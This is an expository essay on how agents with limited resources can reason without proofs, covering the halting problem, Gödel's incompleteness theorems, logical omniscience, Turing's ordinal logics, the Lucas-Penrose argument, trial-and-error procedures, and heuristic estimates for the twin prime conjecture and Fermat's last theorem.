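# Approximate reasoning in place of proof for agents with limited resources

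## Proof, undecidability and agents with limited resources

A mathematical proof settles a question permanently, but proofs take time to find, many questions have no known proof, and some have no proof in the system being used. Without a proof, people guess by working out a few cases and extrapolating, running a test that rarely fails, or assigning a probability to a statement whose truth no further observation of the world would change. Such methods are called approximate reasoning, and logicians, number theorists, computer scientists and philosophers of probability have each studied part of the subject. They have wanted to know how well a guess can substitute for a missing proof, and what someone who relies on the guess can safely expect.

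### Formal systems and the halting problem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference for which an algorithm can recognise whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step applies a rule correctly. A proof is a finite sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A computer can therefore check any proposed proof. It can also list every proof in the system, shortest first, by running through all strings of symbols in order of length and keeping those that pass the check. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, which has axioms for zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction (if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it). Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory is much stronger. With the axiom of choice added, it more than suffices for all ordinary mathematics, according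 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*.

A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves one or the other. It is sound if everything it proves is true. More generally, any procedure that never accepts a false statement is called sound. A sound system is consistent, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system can still prove false statements.

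In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine whether any given computer program ever stops, a question known as the halting problem. Running a program will confirm that it stops, if it does, but a program that is still running after a million years may yet stop. *PHYS771 Lecture 3*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, gives a short version of Turing's argument. Suppose that a program P always answers the question correctly. P can then be modified to make a program P′ that takes the code of any program Q and uses P to find out whether Q stops when given its own code as input. P′ then runs forever if Q stops, and stops if Q runs forever. When given its own code, P′ must therefore stop if it runs forever and run forever if it stops. This is a contradiction, so P′ cannot exist, and since P′ is an easy modification of P, P cannot exist either.

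Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, predates the undecidability of the halting problem but follows from it almost immediately. Suppose a formal system could express statements about programs and was both sound and complete. To find out whether a program stops, we could list the system's proofs until we found one of either "this program stops" or "this program never stops". We would eventually find one because the system is complete, and its conclusion would be true because the system is sound. This procedure would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So a sound system that can describe programs must leave some statement about them neither proved nor refuted. Logicians call such a statement independent of the system.

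In *Incompleteness via the halting problem*, the logician Jeremy Avigad (2005) extracts an explicit unprovable sentence from the argument. He uses a machine that reads a number x and searches the proofs of a system T for a proof that machine x never stops on input x. The machine stops if it finds one. Suppose this machine has number m and is run on input m. If T proved that m never stops on m, the machine would find that proof and stop. T could then verify the stopping run step by step, and would contradict itself. So if T is consistent, it has no such proof, the search goes on forever, and "m never stops on m" is true but unprovable in T. To show that T also doesn't prove the false statement that m stops on m, Avigad needs an assumption slightly stronger than consistency, namely that T never proves that some number has a property while also refuting the property for each number in turn.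 J. Barkley Rosser removed the need for this extra assumption in 1936, so the modern theorem covers every consistent formal system that contains a certain modest amount of arithmetic.

Aaronson's proof of Rosser's version, in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, applies directly to guessing. He considers a program that must always answer "accept" or "reject" when given the description of another program. If the other program stops and accepts, or stops and rejects, the answer has to match. If the other program runs forever, either answer is allowed. Even with this freedom, no program can meet the requirement. For any guesser that always answers, one can write a second program that runs the guesser on the second program's own description and then does the opposite of the guess. Any guesser that always answers is therefore wrong about some program that stops, even though running that program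 to the end would have given the correct answer.

A sentence is independent only relative to a particular system, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against reading Gödel's theorem as showing that some truths are beyond proof altogether. Adding the independent sentence as an axiom gives a new system that trivially proves it. The new system has independent sentences of its own, and adding more axioms never ends this process as long as a computer can still recognise them. Some weaker theories are complete, including arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, and elementary Euclidean geometry.

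### How a question stays unsettled

An agent without a proof may be in any of three quite different situations.

A proof may exist but require more resources than an agent has. Marin Mersenne, a seventeenth-century French friar, asserted that 2^p − 1 is prime for eleven values of p up to 257. The survey *Mersenne's Numbers* reproduces his list, which includes 67, but credits him with no proved result. In 1876 Édouard Lucas proved that 2^67 − 1, a 21-digit number, is not prime, though PrimePages' *193707721* notes that he did not find its factors. Frank Nelson Cole presented the factors, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287, to the American Mathematical Society in 1903. In the well-known story, he worked out 2^67 − 1 on one board and the product of the factors on another, then sat down to applause without having spoken. The story comes from Eric Temple Bell, whom ThatsMaths' *Lecture sans paroles*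 (2016) lists among Cole's doctoral students. The historian Leo Corry's *Hunting Prime Numbers* quotes it from a book that Bell published almost half a century after the meeting, so the details deserve some caution.

Bell also asked Cole how long the search had taken. Cole replied, "Three years of Sundays", according to the Mathematical Association of America. Checking the result took one multiplication. Someone who tried prime divisors in order would test more than ten million of them before reaching the smaller factor. Lucas had shown that the number is composite without such a search, and a present-day computer finds Cole's factors in a moment. How long an answer takes therefore depends on the question, the method and the machine.

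Sometimes nobody has a proof or a refutation, or knows whether one exists. For example, the conjecture that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, has long remained unproved. Aaronson uses the example of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. A simple program can test 4, 6, 8 and so on, stopping only if it finds an even number that is not such a sum. The conjecture is true if and only if this program runs forever.

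If Goldbach's conjecture is false, a counterexample exists, and Peano arithmetic can verify it. A proof that the conjecture is independent of Peano arithmetic would therefore show that it is true. This argument does not apply to the twin prime conjecture. However long the stretch without a pair, another pair may follow, and a computer search can neither confirm nor refute the conjecture.

In the remaining case, the sentence is independent of the system. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem supplies the standard example. Proofs are finite strings that a computer can check, so "no proof in this system ends in 0 = 1" amounts to a statement about numbers, and Peano arithmetic can express it about itself. By the second theorem, no consistent system with enough arithmetic proves its own consistency statement. Peano arithmetic doesn't refute its consistency statement either, provided that it never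 proves that a program stops when the program runs forever. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it stays consistent when we add the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The enlarged system is then the simplest example of a system that is consistent but unsound, since the added axiom is false.

Peano arithmetic can be proved consistent in a stronger system. Set theory, for example, has an axiom that provides an infinite set, from which one can construct a structure that satisfies all the axioms of arithmetic. Proving set theory consistent requires still stronger axioms, and so on without end. At some point trust has to rest on something other than a proof from weaker assumptions, and some philosophers have suggested that it rests on a power of human intuition that no machine shares.

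An agent that has checked a billion candidate proofs without success usually does not know whether the next one will work, whether a proof exists but lies far beyond anything it could ever search, or whether there is no proof. Mathematicians sometimes prove that a statement is independent. Gödel and Paul Cohen did this for the continuum hypothesis, a question about the sizes of infinite sets, each proving half of the result, in 1939 and 1963. But there is no general method for doing this, because a program that could tell which statements have proofs in Peano arithmetic could also tell which programs stop, and no program can do that.

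### Logical omniscience

Probability theory is the obvious tool for an agent that is unsure. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and an agent's credences are coherent if they obey the probability axioms and respect every logical implication. The second requirement causes trouble because every logical truth must get credence 1, and a statement must get at least as much credence as anything that implies it. Someone certain of the axioms of arithmetic must then be certain of every theorem, including those nobody has proved yet. By this standard, anyone who accepted basic arithmetic in Mersenne's day should have been sure that 2^67 − 1 is composite. This ideal, in which an agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs, is called logical omniscience.

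Leonard Savage, a statistician who did much to develop the theory of probability as personal belief, raised the difficulty in a 1967 passage reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. He imagined a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, this person would have to compute the digit, even if computing it costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for "the cost of thinking". He was inclined to think that the attempt would end in paradox, but he could not prove it.

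Theorists have had reasons for keeping such an inconvenient assumption. In the usual construction, probability is spread over the possible ways the world might be. The number 2^67 − 1 is composite in all of them, so the probability that it is composite must be 1. A betting argument supports the same conclusion. Someone whose credence that the number is prime is one half would consider fifty cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is. Cole could sell that ticket without risk, because arithmetic alone guarantees that the buyer will lose. In the survey *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Garrabrant (2019), two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the general point that an agent can rule out all sure losses only if it knows all the consequences of its beliefs, and that anyone who has followed those consequences further can take its money.

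More computing power would not make the ideal achievable because, as Demski and Garrabrant note, no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with a sufficiently rich theory. Suppose a program computed coherent credences and assigned probability 1 to the axioms of arithmetic. One could then go through all sentences in order, at each step adopting the sentence or its negation, whichever the program first finds to have positive probability alongside those already adopted. The result would be a complete and consistent formal system containing arithmetic, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

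Several writers have tried to relax the ideal. I. J. Good replaced the doubtful digit with an accomplice who knows it and withholds some information, so that the agent can be coherently unsure of what the accomplice knows. This works formally, but the agent's uncertainty is then about the accomplice instead of the digit. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane kept omniscience as the standard and measured how far an agent's credences fall short of it. Haim Gaifman proposed holding an agent only to a limited set of deductions.

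### Answering without a proof

The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that a theory of rational choice should fit the computing capacities that organisms actually have. In this spirit, a bounded agent is one that must answer or act with limited time, memory and computation. Such an agent has logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from what it already knows rather than about facts of the world.

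An agent could try to keep silent until it has a proof, but this often doesn't help, because silence has consequences too. A person who declines Savage's bet gives up whatever the bet was worth, and a deadline passes whether or not the calculation is finished. Searching for a proof also requires guesses. Cole knew from Lucas's work that the factors existed, but he had no theorem showing that he could find them in the Sundays he had, so he had to judge that before he started.

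Logical uncertainty also affects questions that look purely empirical. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows the true laws of physics and the initial state of its world, but can infer the consequences only very approximately. Such an agent also cannot use the textbook method of learning from observation, which is to raise or lower confidence in a hypothesis according to how well it predicted what happened. If the agent cannot work out what the hypothesis predicts, it does not know how much to change its confidence.

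So the agent guesses, and then it matters a great deal what comes with the guess. One natural thing to bound is error. But for an independent sentence no proof within the system will ever arrive to expose an error, and for an expensive question it may arrive too late, so some guarantees concern bets or rival methods instead. The main kinds are these:

- The method is never wrong: whatever it asserts is true, though it may decline to answer or never finish.
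- On every question, however awkward, it is wrong with only a small probability, and this probability is over random choices that the agent itself makes, such as coin flips.
- It is wrong on only a small share of the questions in some specified collection, though on a particular question it may be wrong every time.
- It is eventually right: from some moment on its answers are correct and stay so, but the agent may have no way of telling when that moment has come.
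- Nobody can exploit it without limit: a bettor of a specified kind, who risks only a bounded sum against the agent's credences, cannot make unbounded profits.
- It does at least as well as a specified rival method that has the same budget of time and computation.

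## Whether intuition can decide what proof cannot

Mathematicians are often sure of statements that their formal system does not prove. For example, most people who work with Peano arithmetic believe it is consistent, although Peano arithmetic cannot prove this. In his Princeton doctoral thesis, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1938), Turing tried to find out how much of mathematics depends on such judgements.

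Turing described mathematical reasoning as a combination of two faculties, intuition and ingenuity. Intuition consists of making spontaneous judgements without conscious reasoning, and these are often but not always correct. For example, someone may judge at once that every positive integer factorises into primes in only one way, then reach the same result by a detailed argument. That argument also rests on intuitive judgements, but they are less open to criticism than the original one. Ingenuity consists of arranging propositions, and perhaps drawings, so that nobody can seriously doubt the intuitive steps that remain. Turing did not address the psychology of intuition. The essay *Alan Turing* remarks that his writing from this period accepts uncritically that people recognise truth by intuition, and does not suggest what the brain might be doing when they do.

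A formal system requires intuition at the start, when somebody has to judge that the axioms are true and the rules valid. After that, finding a proof takes only ingenuity, and in principle not even that, because a computer can list all the proofs until the right one turns up. In Turing's phrase, "ingenuity is replaced by patience". Before Gödel, some mathematicians had hoped that a finite number of rules would remove the need for any further intuition. Since this is impossible, Turing looked for a logic in which the intuitive steps would be clearly marked and would strain the intuition as little as possible.

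### Adding consistency statements

One way to strengthen a system is to add the axiom that it is consistent. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the axiom that Tₙ is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, each system is strictly stronger than the one before, as *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) explains. *Busy beavers gone wild* (2009) adds that "soundness is inherited by consistency extensions". If a system is sound, the axiom that it is consistent is true, and adding a true axiom keeps the system sound.

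The process can continue past all the finite stages. Combining the axioms of T₀, T₁, T₂ and the rest gives a system T_ω, where ω is the first position after all the finite ones. T_ω does not prove its own consistency either, so we can add the statement that it is consistent to get T_ω+1, and so on. The indices are ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers while keeping every descending sequence finite.

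Writing "T_ω is consistent" in the language of arithmetic requires a finite description of the axioms of T_ω, such as a program that lists them. An ordinal notation is a finite description of this kind, in effect a program that generates all the stages below a given ordinal. Many programs describe the same ordinal, and the choice between them matters a great deal.

Turing proved a completeness theorem about these extensions for statements of the form "every number passes this test", where the test is a computation that always finishes. Goldbach's conjecture, Fermat's last theorem and the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent all have this form. The theorem, as stated in *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings* (2024), is that for each true statement of this form, there is a notation for ω + 1 whose system proves it. This looks like a way around incompleteness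 for a large and important class of statements.

To prove Goldbach's conjecture by Turing's method, we write a program that lists the systems T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, but tests one more even number before listing each system. As long as every number tested is the sum of two primes, the program continues the list. If it finds one that isn't, it lists a system that has its own consistency as an axiom, and any such system is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. Let U be the system that combines all the listed systems. Peano arithmetic can reproduce this reasoning, so it proves that if Goldbach's conjecture is false, U is inconsistent. The next stage adds the axiom that U is consistent, and Goldbach's conjecture follows in one step.

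If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the program never departs from the ordinary list, U is T_ω, and the added axiom is true. If the conjecture is false, U is inconsistent, and the final system proves Goldbach's conjecture only because it proves everything. To trust the proof, we have to know that the program is a notation for ω, which it is only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Turing wrote that the completeness theorem "as usual is of no value". He observed that one could use it to prove Fermat's last theorem, but only by assuming the theorem when accepting a certain formula as a notation.

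Intuition is therefore now needed to recognise notations rather than to choose axioms, and recognising notations is at least as hard as answering any question in arithmetic. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) proves a result, going back to the logician Stephen Kleene, that matches every arithmetical sentence with a program describing an ordering. The sentence is true exactly when every descending sequence in the ordering ends. Anyone who could always recognise orderings with this property could settle every arithmetical question, which no program can do.

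The theorem also ruled out another use Turing had considered for ordinals. According to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), he had thought of measuring a theorem's depth by the ordinal needed to prove it. But with a suitable notation, every true statement of the "every number passes" form has a proof at ω + 1, so they would all count as equally shallow. Pakhomov and colleagues point out that no single notation proves them all, because its system would be a consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, with axioms a computer could list, that proved every truth of this form, and no such system can exist.

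Turing suspected that adding stronger axioms would make every truth of arithmetic provable, including statements like the twin prime conjecture that do not have the "every number passes" form. Instead of an axiom stating that the system is consistent, one adds for each sentence the axiom that if the system proves the sentence, then the sentence is true. Solomon Feferman refuted Turing's conjecture in 1962, but he also showed that it holds if each axiom covers all the numerical instances of a formula at once. Pakhomov and colleagues worked out how many stages are needed. If the twin prime conjecture is true, for example, ω + 1 stages are again enough to prove it. The same problem arises here, because Feferman's original proof, like Turing's, describes the axioms so that we know we have the intended system only if we already know that the target sentence is true.

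An obvious remedy is to allow only natural notations, such as the plain list T₀, T₁, T₂ for ω. Turing considered fixing one notation for a large ordinal and using only the notations it supplies for smaller ones. This restores a ranking of theorems by depth, but everything provable then lies inside a single formal system, which is incomplete. *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings* reports that logicians have since used natural notations to classify the consequences of particular theories, including Peano arithmetic, though what makes a notation natural is a recognised problem. Welch, in *Some Reflections on Alan Turing's Centenary*, calls the results of Turing's thesis equivocal and thinks they may have disappointed him.

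### Knowing that one's own reasoning is sound

Some later writers claimed much more for human intuition. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that Gödel's theorem shows that minds are not machines. The argument of Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, has the following steps:

1. A machine that produces statements of arithmetic applies fixed rules to fixed starting points, so its output consists of the theorems of some formal system S.
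2. If S is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, there is a sentence G, the Gödel sentence of S, that is true exactly if S does not prove it. S does not prove G, so G is true.
3. A human who follows this reasoning can see that G is true.
4. The human can therefore do something that the machine cannot, and the machine is not an adequate model of the human mind.

Reprogramming the machine to output its Gödel sentence G doesn't solve the problem, because the new machine has another Gödel sentence. Even a machine that generates an infinite series of Gödel sentences has one that is not in the series. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* quotes Lucas as offering "a schema" for disproving any plausible mechanist thesis, rather than a single conclusive proof.

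The problem is in the third step. The human has proved that if S is consistent, then G is true. Standard systems prove this conditional about themselves, so the machine can usually prove it too. To assert G itself, the human needs to know that S is consistent. Most mathematicians would say they know this about Peano arithmetic, and they can point to a proof in set theory. But S is supposed to capture everything the human can establish about arithmetic by any means. If the human is S, and S is consistent, then by Gödel's second theorem the human cannot prove that S is consistent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Hilary Putnam put this objection to Lucas before the paper appeared.

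Lucas's schema also fails for inconsistent machines. An inconsistent system proves everything, including its own Gödel sentence, which is therefore false. Anyone who asserted the Gödel sentence of every proposed machine would assert a falsehood for each inconsistent one, and no algorithm picks out the consistent ones. In *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, Krajewski (2020) proves general theorems which imply that Lucas's arithmetic is itself inconsistent.

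The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several of Lucas's answers. He granted that people contradict themselves, but said that these contradictions are "mistakes rather than set policies", which we drop when we notice them. An inconsistent machine, he argued, would affirm anything at all, and people do not. This reply assumes that the machine draws every consequence of a contradiction. A machine might never combine two conflicting beliefs, or might use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. Lucas also suggested that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all, but even if we do, that does not show that we are consistent.

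Other critics accepted for the sake of argument that people are consistent. Paul Benacerraf pointed out that writing down a system's Gödel sentence requires understanding the system well, and the system that describes a human mind may be too complicated for any human to understand. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help. C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would be inconsistent if he asserted it, so it is true, and others can see that it is. Lucas therefore has the same kind of blind spot that he finds in machines.

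The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument, and in 1994 he gave a version meant to avoid examining a particular machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy bases its account on a summary by the philosopher David Chalmers. Suppose a formal system F captures a mathematician's reasoning. She knows her reasoning is sound, so she concludes that F is sound. Let F′ be F plus the assumption that she is F. If she is F, then F′ is sound too, so she can see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. Gödel's theorem implies that F′ cannot prove this sentence. But she has just derived it using only her own reasoning and the assumption that she is F, so F′ does prove it. Penrose takes the contradiction to show that no formal system captures her reasoning.

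The contradiction could equally show that she doesn't know she is sound. By Gödel's second theorem, a formal system that proved its own soundness, and therefore its own consistency, would be inconsistent. Chalmers considers the premise that she knows she is sound the weakest point of the argument, and tries to show that it leads to a contradiction by itself. The history of mathematics doesn't support the premise either. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem (that four colours are enough for any map), which was accepted until Percy Heawood found the error in 1890. The computer scientist Drew McDermott used this case to question whether anything like a certifiably sound system could describe how mathematicians work.

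Penrose replied that mathematicians correct such errors, and that his argument concerns only what they regard as unassailably true. McDermott found this notion too vague. If "unassailable" excludes everything mathematicians later withdraw, Kempe's proof was never unassailable, but nobody could have known this in 1880. If it covers whatever competent mathematicians are certain of at the time, it has sometimes covered mistakes. Neither reading gives a mathematician a reliable way to recognise that her reasoning is sound when she judges it.

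Gödel drew a weaker conclusion in a 1951 lecture, that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or there are equations in whole numbers whose solvability is absolutely undecidable. Lucas thought it clear that Gödel rejected the second possibility, but the theorem does not establish which holds. Megill's *Are We Paraconsistent* also reduces the Lucas-Penrose argument to a disjunction, under which people may still be Turing machines if their logic is paraconsistent.

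Turing's conclusion was almost the opposite of Lucas's. In a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947, quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*, he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". Gödel's theorem limits machines that never assert a falsehood, and mathematicians do not meet that standard. In *Computing machinery and intelligence*, Turing (1950) returned to the objection from Gödel's theorem and held that such limits on machines do not show the human intellect to be superior.

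### Explanations and plausibility arguments

Even if people are fallible, they may still have good reasons for what they believe. There are many statements that nobody can prove but few mathematicians doubt, such as that there are infinitely many twin primes and that π + e is irrational. Aaronson gives these examples in *Explanation-Gödel and Plausibility-Gödel* and writes that it would take "a ludicrous conspiracy" to make them false. Even if some truths have no proof, one might hope that every truth has a convincing heuristic explanation of this sort.

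Aaronson shows that explanations cannot support every true statement if a computer can check them and they never support a false one. Let E be a program that accepts or rejects proposed explanations. Gödel's construction gives a sentence S(E) that amounts to "E accepts no explanation of this sentence". If S(E) were false, E would accept an explanation of a false statement, which the assumption rules out. S(E) is therefore true, and E accepts no explanation of it.

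The argument for incompleteness assumes only that a computer can check the proofs and that they never establish a falsehood. It doesn't require them to go from axioms to a theorem by rigid rules, as we usually picture proofs doing, so any system of explanations with both properties counts as a proof system. Joshua Zelinsky, commenting on Aaronson's post, gave the more concrete example of heuristics that number theorists use to predict whether a polynomial equation has finitely or infinitely many whole-number solutions. No computable heuristic can be right about every such equation, because we could use it to solve the halting problem.

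Unlike a proof, a plausibility argument supports a statement in a way that further reflection may overturn. Aaronson learned the following construction from his former student Paul Christiano. Let P be a program that accepts or rejects plausibility arguments, and let S(P) be the sentence "P accepts no argument for this sentence". If S(P) is true, P accepts no plausibility argument for it. If S(P) is false, P accepts some argument for it, and running P on that argument is enough to refute S(P).

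A plausibility system can accept an argument for a false statement and still be viable. Many people have found it plausible, for instance, that switching doors makes no difference in the Monty Hall problem, though it does. Still, Aaronson finds it strange that an argument's own existence should contradict it. The construction also rules out a system one might have wanted, which accepts an argument for every true statement but none for a statement that a finite computation can refute. If P accepts an argument for every true statement, then S(P) can't be true. It is therefore false, and P accepts an argument for it even though a finite computation refutes it.

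Zelinsky pointed out that P could support every true statement simply by accepting everything. But every false statement would then have an accepted argument too, so acceptance would not help us distinguish true statements from false ones. A useful system has to be selective, and it is hard to say exactly how. Ideally, statements that follow from plausible statements would also be plausible. Another commenter objected that an argument no longer seems plausible once we see it lead to a contradiction, so plausibility cannot pass along a chain of deductions as truth does. Aaronson agreed, and said that Christiano and his colleagues were working on these problems.

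He also expected that a formal account would need probabilities at some point, even though a mathematical statement is either true or false. The sentence "this sentence is false" cannot consistently be true or false, but if it has a probability q, then q must equal 1 − q, so q is 1/2.

### Guesses that can change

An agent can also give an answer now and change it later. Putnam and E. Mark Gold each published a paper about such procedures in the same 1965 issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. In *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, Putnam (1965) starts with an ordinary method for answering yes-or-no questions, then allows it to change its answer any finite number of times and doesn't require it to indicate when an answer is final.

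A trial-and-error procedure computes a guess f(x, t) for every question x and every stage t, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. It succeeds if, for every x, the guesses eventually settle permanently on the correct answer, which is then the limit of f(x, t) as t grows.

For the halting problem, the procedure at stage t is to run the program for t steps and answer "halts" if it has halted by then, and "never halts" otherwise. If a program halts after exactly 1,000 steps, the answer is wrong from stage 1 to stage 999 and right from then on. If a program runs forever, the answer is right from the first stage. So the procedure is eventually right about every program, and it changes its answer at most once.

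The procedure may have to revise the answer "never halts" at any later stage, but the answer "halts" is final. At every stage it wrongly guesses "never halts" for the infinitely many programs that will halt later, though it eventually corrects each mistake. Putnam writes that even when we have reached the correct answer, "we are never sure" that we have. If a computer could calculate for each program a stage after which the guess would not change, we could solve the halting problem by running the program up to that stage.

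No computable function limits how long a wrong guess may last, because the longest run of any halting program of a given length eventually outgrows every computable function of that length. The busy beaver function, which records the largest output of any halting program of a given size, grows in a similar way. *Busy beavers gone wild* proves that Turing's extensions of arithmetic can establish each of its values, given a suitable notation for that value. But no program could supply those notations, since one could then compute the function by searching for the proofs.

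A procedure of this kind also applies to sentences that have no proof. An agent can guess that Goldbach's conjecture is true until it finds a counterexample. If the conjecture is true, the agent is right from the start, whether or not Peano arithmetic proves it. For any sentence, the agent can also search for a proof and a refutation at the same time, and guess that the sentence is independent of Peano arithmetic until it finds one. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, this procedure eventually classifies every sentence correctly, but a guess of "independent" is never final.

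Some questions need more than one change of answer, such as whether exactly one of two given programs halts. The agent starts with "no", changes to "yes" when one of them halts, and changes back if the other does too. Putnam proved that a fixed limit on the number of changes is enough for exactly those classes of questions built from finitely many halting-type questions using "and", "or" and "not".

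If there is no fixed limit, trial and error reaches further. By the limit lemma, which *On the arithmetical complexity of models* (2025) credits to Joseph Shoenfield, a class of questions is within its reach if and only if there are two computable tests of the following kind. The answer is "yes" exactly when some number a passes the first test against every number b, and "no" exactly when some number a passes the second against every b. Putnam's procedure goes through the candidates 0, 1, 2 and so on, looking for failures in both tests, and gives whichever answer has the earliest candidate that has not yet failed. Every false candidate eventually fails, and only finitely many come before the first genuine one, which never fails, so the procedure settles on the right answer.

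These are also exactly the questions that a computer could answer with certainty if it could look up the correct answer to any halting problem. It would run the trial-and-error procedure and check at each stage whether the current guess will ever change. This is a halting problem because it amounts to whether a program that waits for a change and then stops will ever stop. If it never will, the computer can report the current guess as final.

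Trial and error cannot decide whether an arbitrary program prints infinitely many symbols. For any procedure that tries, one can write a program that runs the procedure on the program's own description. The program prints another symbol whenever the procedure's current guess is "finitely many" and prints nothing whenever the guess is "infinitely many". If the guesses settle on "finitely many", the program prints forever, and if they settle on "infinitely many", it stops printing. The procedure therefore either settles on the wrong answer for this program or never settles.

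The twin prime conjecture is a question of this type, namely whether a program that prints a symbol for each new pair of twin primes prints infinitely many symbols. An agent that always answers "infinitely many" may well be right about that program. But no trial-and-error procedure is eventually right about all programs, so the agent's reason for the answer must be specific to the primes.

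## Heuristic arguments for unproved statements

Number theorists have a reason to believe the twin prime conjecture without a proof. They can estimate how many twin primes there should be up to any large number N, and the estimate grows without limit as N grows. This argument is heuristic, which means that it supports the estimate without proving it, and that a further argument can overturn the estimate.

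### The presumption of independence

By the prime number theorem, about one in ln N of the numbers up to N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. For N = 1,000,000 this gives one in 14, and the true share is closer to one in 13. So if x is a random number up to N, x and x + 2 each have about a 1/ln N chance of being prime. The theorem doesn't give the chance that both are prime, which is very hard to calculate.

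In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) fill this gap by presuming that two quantities are independent until we find a reason to think otherwise. We can then multiply the chances that N and N + 2 are prime to get 1/(ln N)², which means about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs up to N. If we also treat different pairs as independent of each other, the probability that there are infinitely many is 1. Christiano and colleagues credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating the rule in essentially this form in 2012. Unlike extrapolation, the argument doesn't require looking at any actual twin primes.

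Whether x is prime affects the chance that x + 2 is prime. Every prime after 2 is odd, and if x is odd then so is x + 2, which doubles the chance that x + 2 is prime. Each odd prime, however, lowers the estimate. For neither number to be a multiple of 3, x must leave remainder 2 when divided by 3. This happens a third of the time, whereas independence would give 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so the estimate needs a factor of 3/4. The same calculation for 5 gives a factor of 15/16. The factors for all the odd primes multiply to about 0.66, known as the twin prime constant. Together with the doubling, they raise the estimate from N/(ln N)² to about 1.32 N/(ln N)². Hardy and Littlewood conjectured that no further correction matters for large N. The data appear to agree, but number theorists expect a proof to be extremely difficult.

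Two kinds of uncertainty remain, and one is chance. Between 10,000 and 10,100, the uncorrected estimate is about one pair of twin primes and the corrected estimate is about one and a half. The interval actually contains four, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. If pairs fell at random, about 7% of such intervals would contain four or more, so the excess is no reason to doubt the argument.

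There may also be structure nobody has noticed. For example, 2 and 3 are the only pair of primes of the form x and x + 1, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Yet the same reasoning gives N/(ln N)² such pairs and probability 1 that there are infinitely many. The probabilities in a heuristic argument measure only chance, so the argument may have missed something even when it gives a probability of 1.

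### How heuristic arguments fail

Fermat's last theorem is the statement that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. To estimate the chance of a solution, we can assume that b is no larger than a. The sum then lies between aⁿ and 2aⁿ, a range of aⁿ numbers. Exactly a of these have the form aⁿ + bⁿ, and the number that are nth powers is proportional to a. If the two properties are independent, the expected number of solutions for a given a is proportional to a²/aⁿ. For n = 4 this is 1/a², which has a finite sum over all a. Christiano and colleagues calculate a 2.8% chance that a solution exists for n = 4, and a 0.14% chance for n = 5.

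They then revise the figure for n = 4 as they notice more facts:

- No solution has a = 6, which lowers the estimate to 2.3%.
- Any solution in which a and b share a factor comes from a smaller solution, which lowers it to 1.4%.
- Both kinds of number are more common near the bottom of the range, which raises it to 1.7%.
- Fourth powers leave only remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 5, which raises it to 2.2%.

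None of these changes the conclusion that there is probably no solution.

For n = 3 the estimate is badly wrong. The expected number of solutions for each a is proportional to 1/a, and the sum of these terms grows to infinity, though very slowly. The argument therefore gives a probability of 1 that solutions exist, with about three expected up to a million. A search up to a million finds none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. The estimate fails because it presumes that different values of a are independent. In fact, any solution generates others by an explicit formula, and a careful analysis shows that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability falls from 1 to 0.

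Christiano and colleagues regard this reversal as unusual, and contrast it with Leonhard Euler's 1769 conjecture that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive whole numbers. The heuristic argument predicts infinitely many solutions, spread very thinly. Noam Elkies proved Euler wrong in 1988. In the smallest solution, d is 422,481.

A more general method replaces the primes with a random set. In the model that Harald Cramér proposed in 1936, each number x above 1 belongs to the set with probability 1/ln x, independently of the others. A statement is probably true of the primes if it is very likely to hold for the random set. The model misses the 30% correction for twin primes, and it wrongly predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1.

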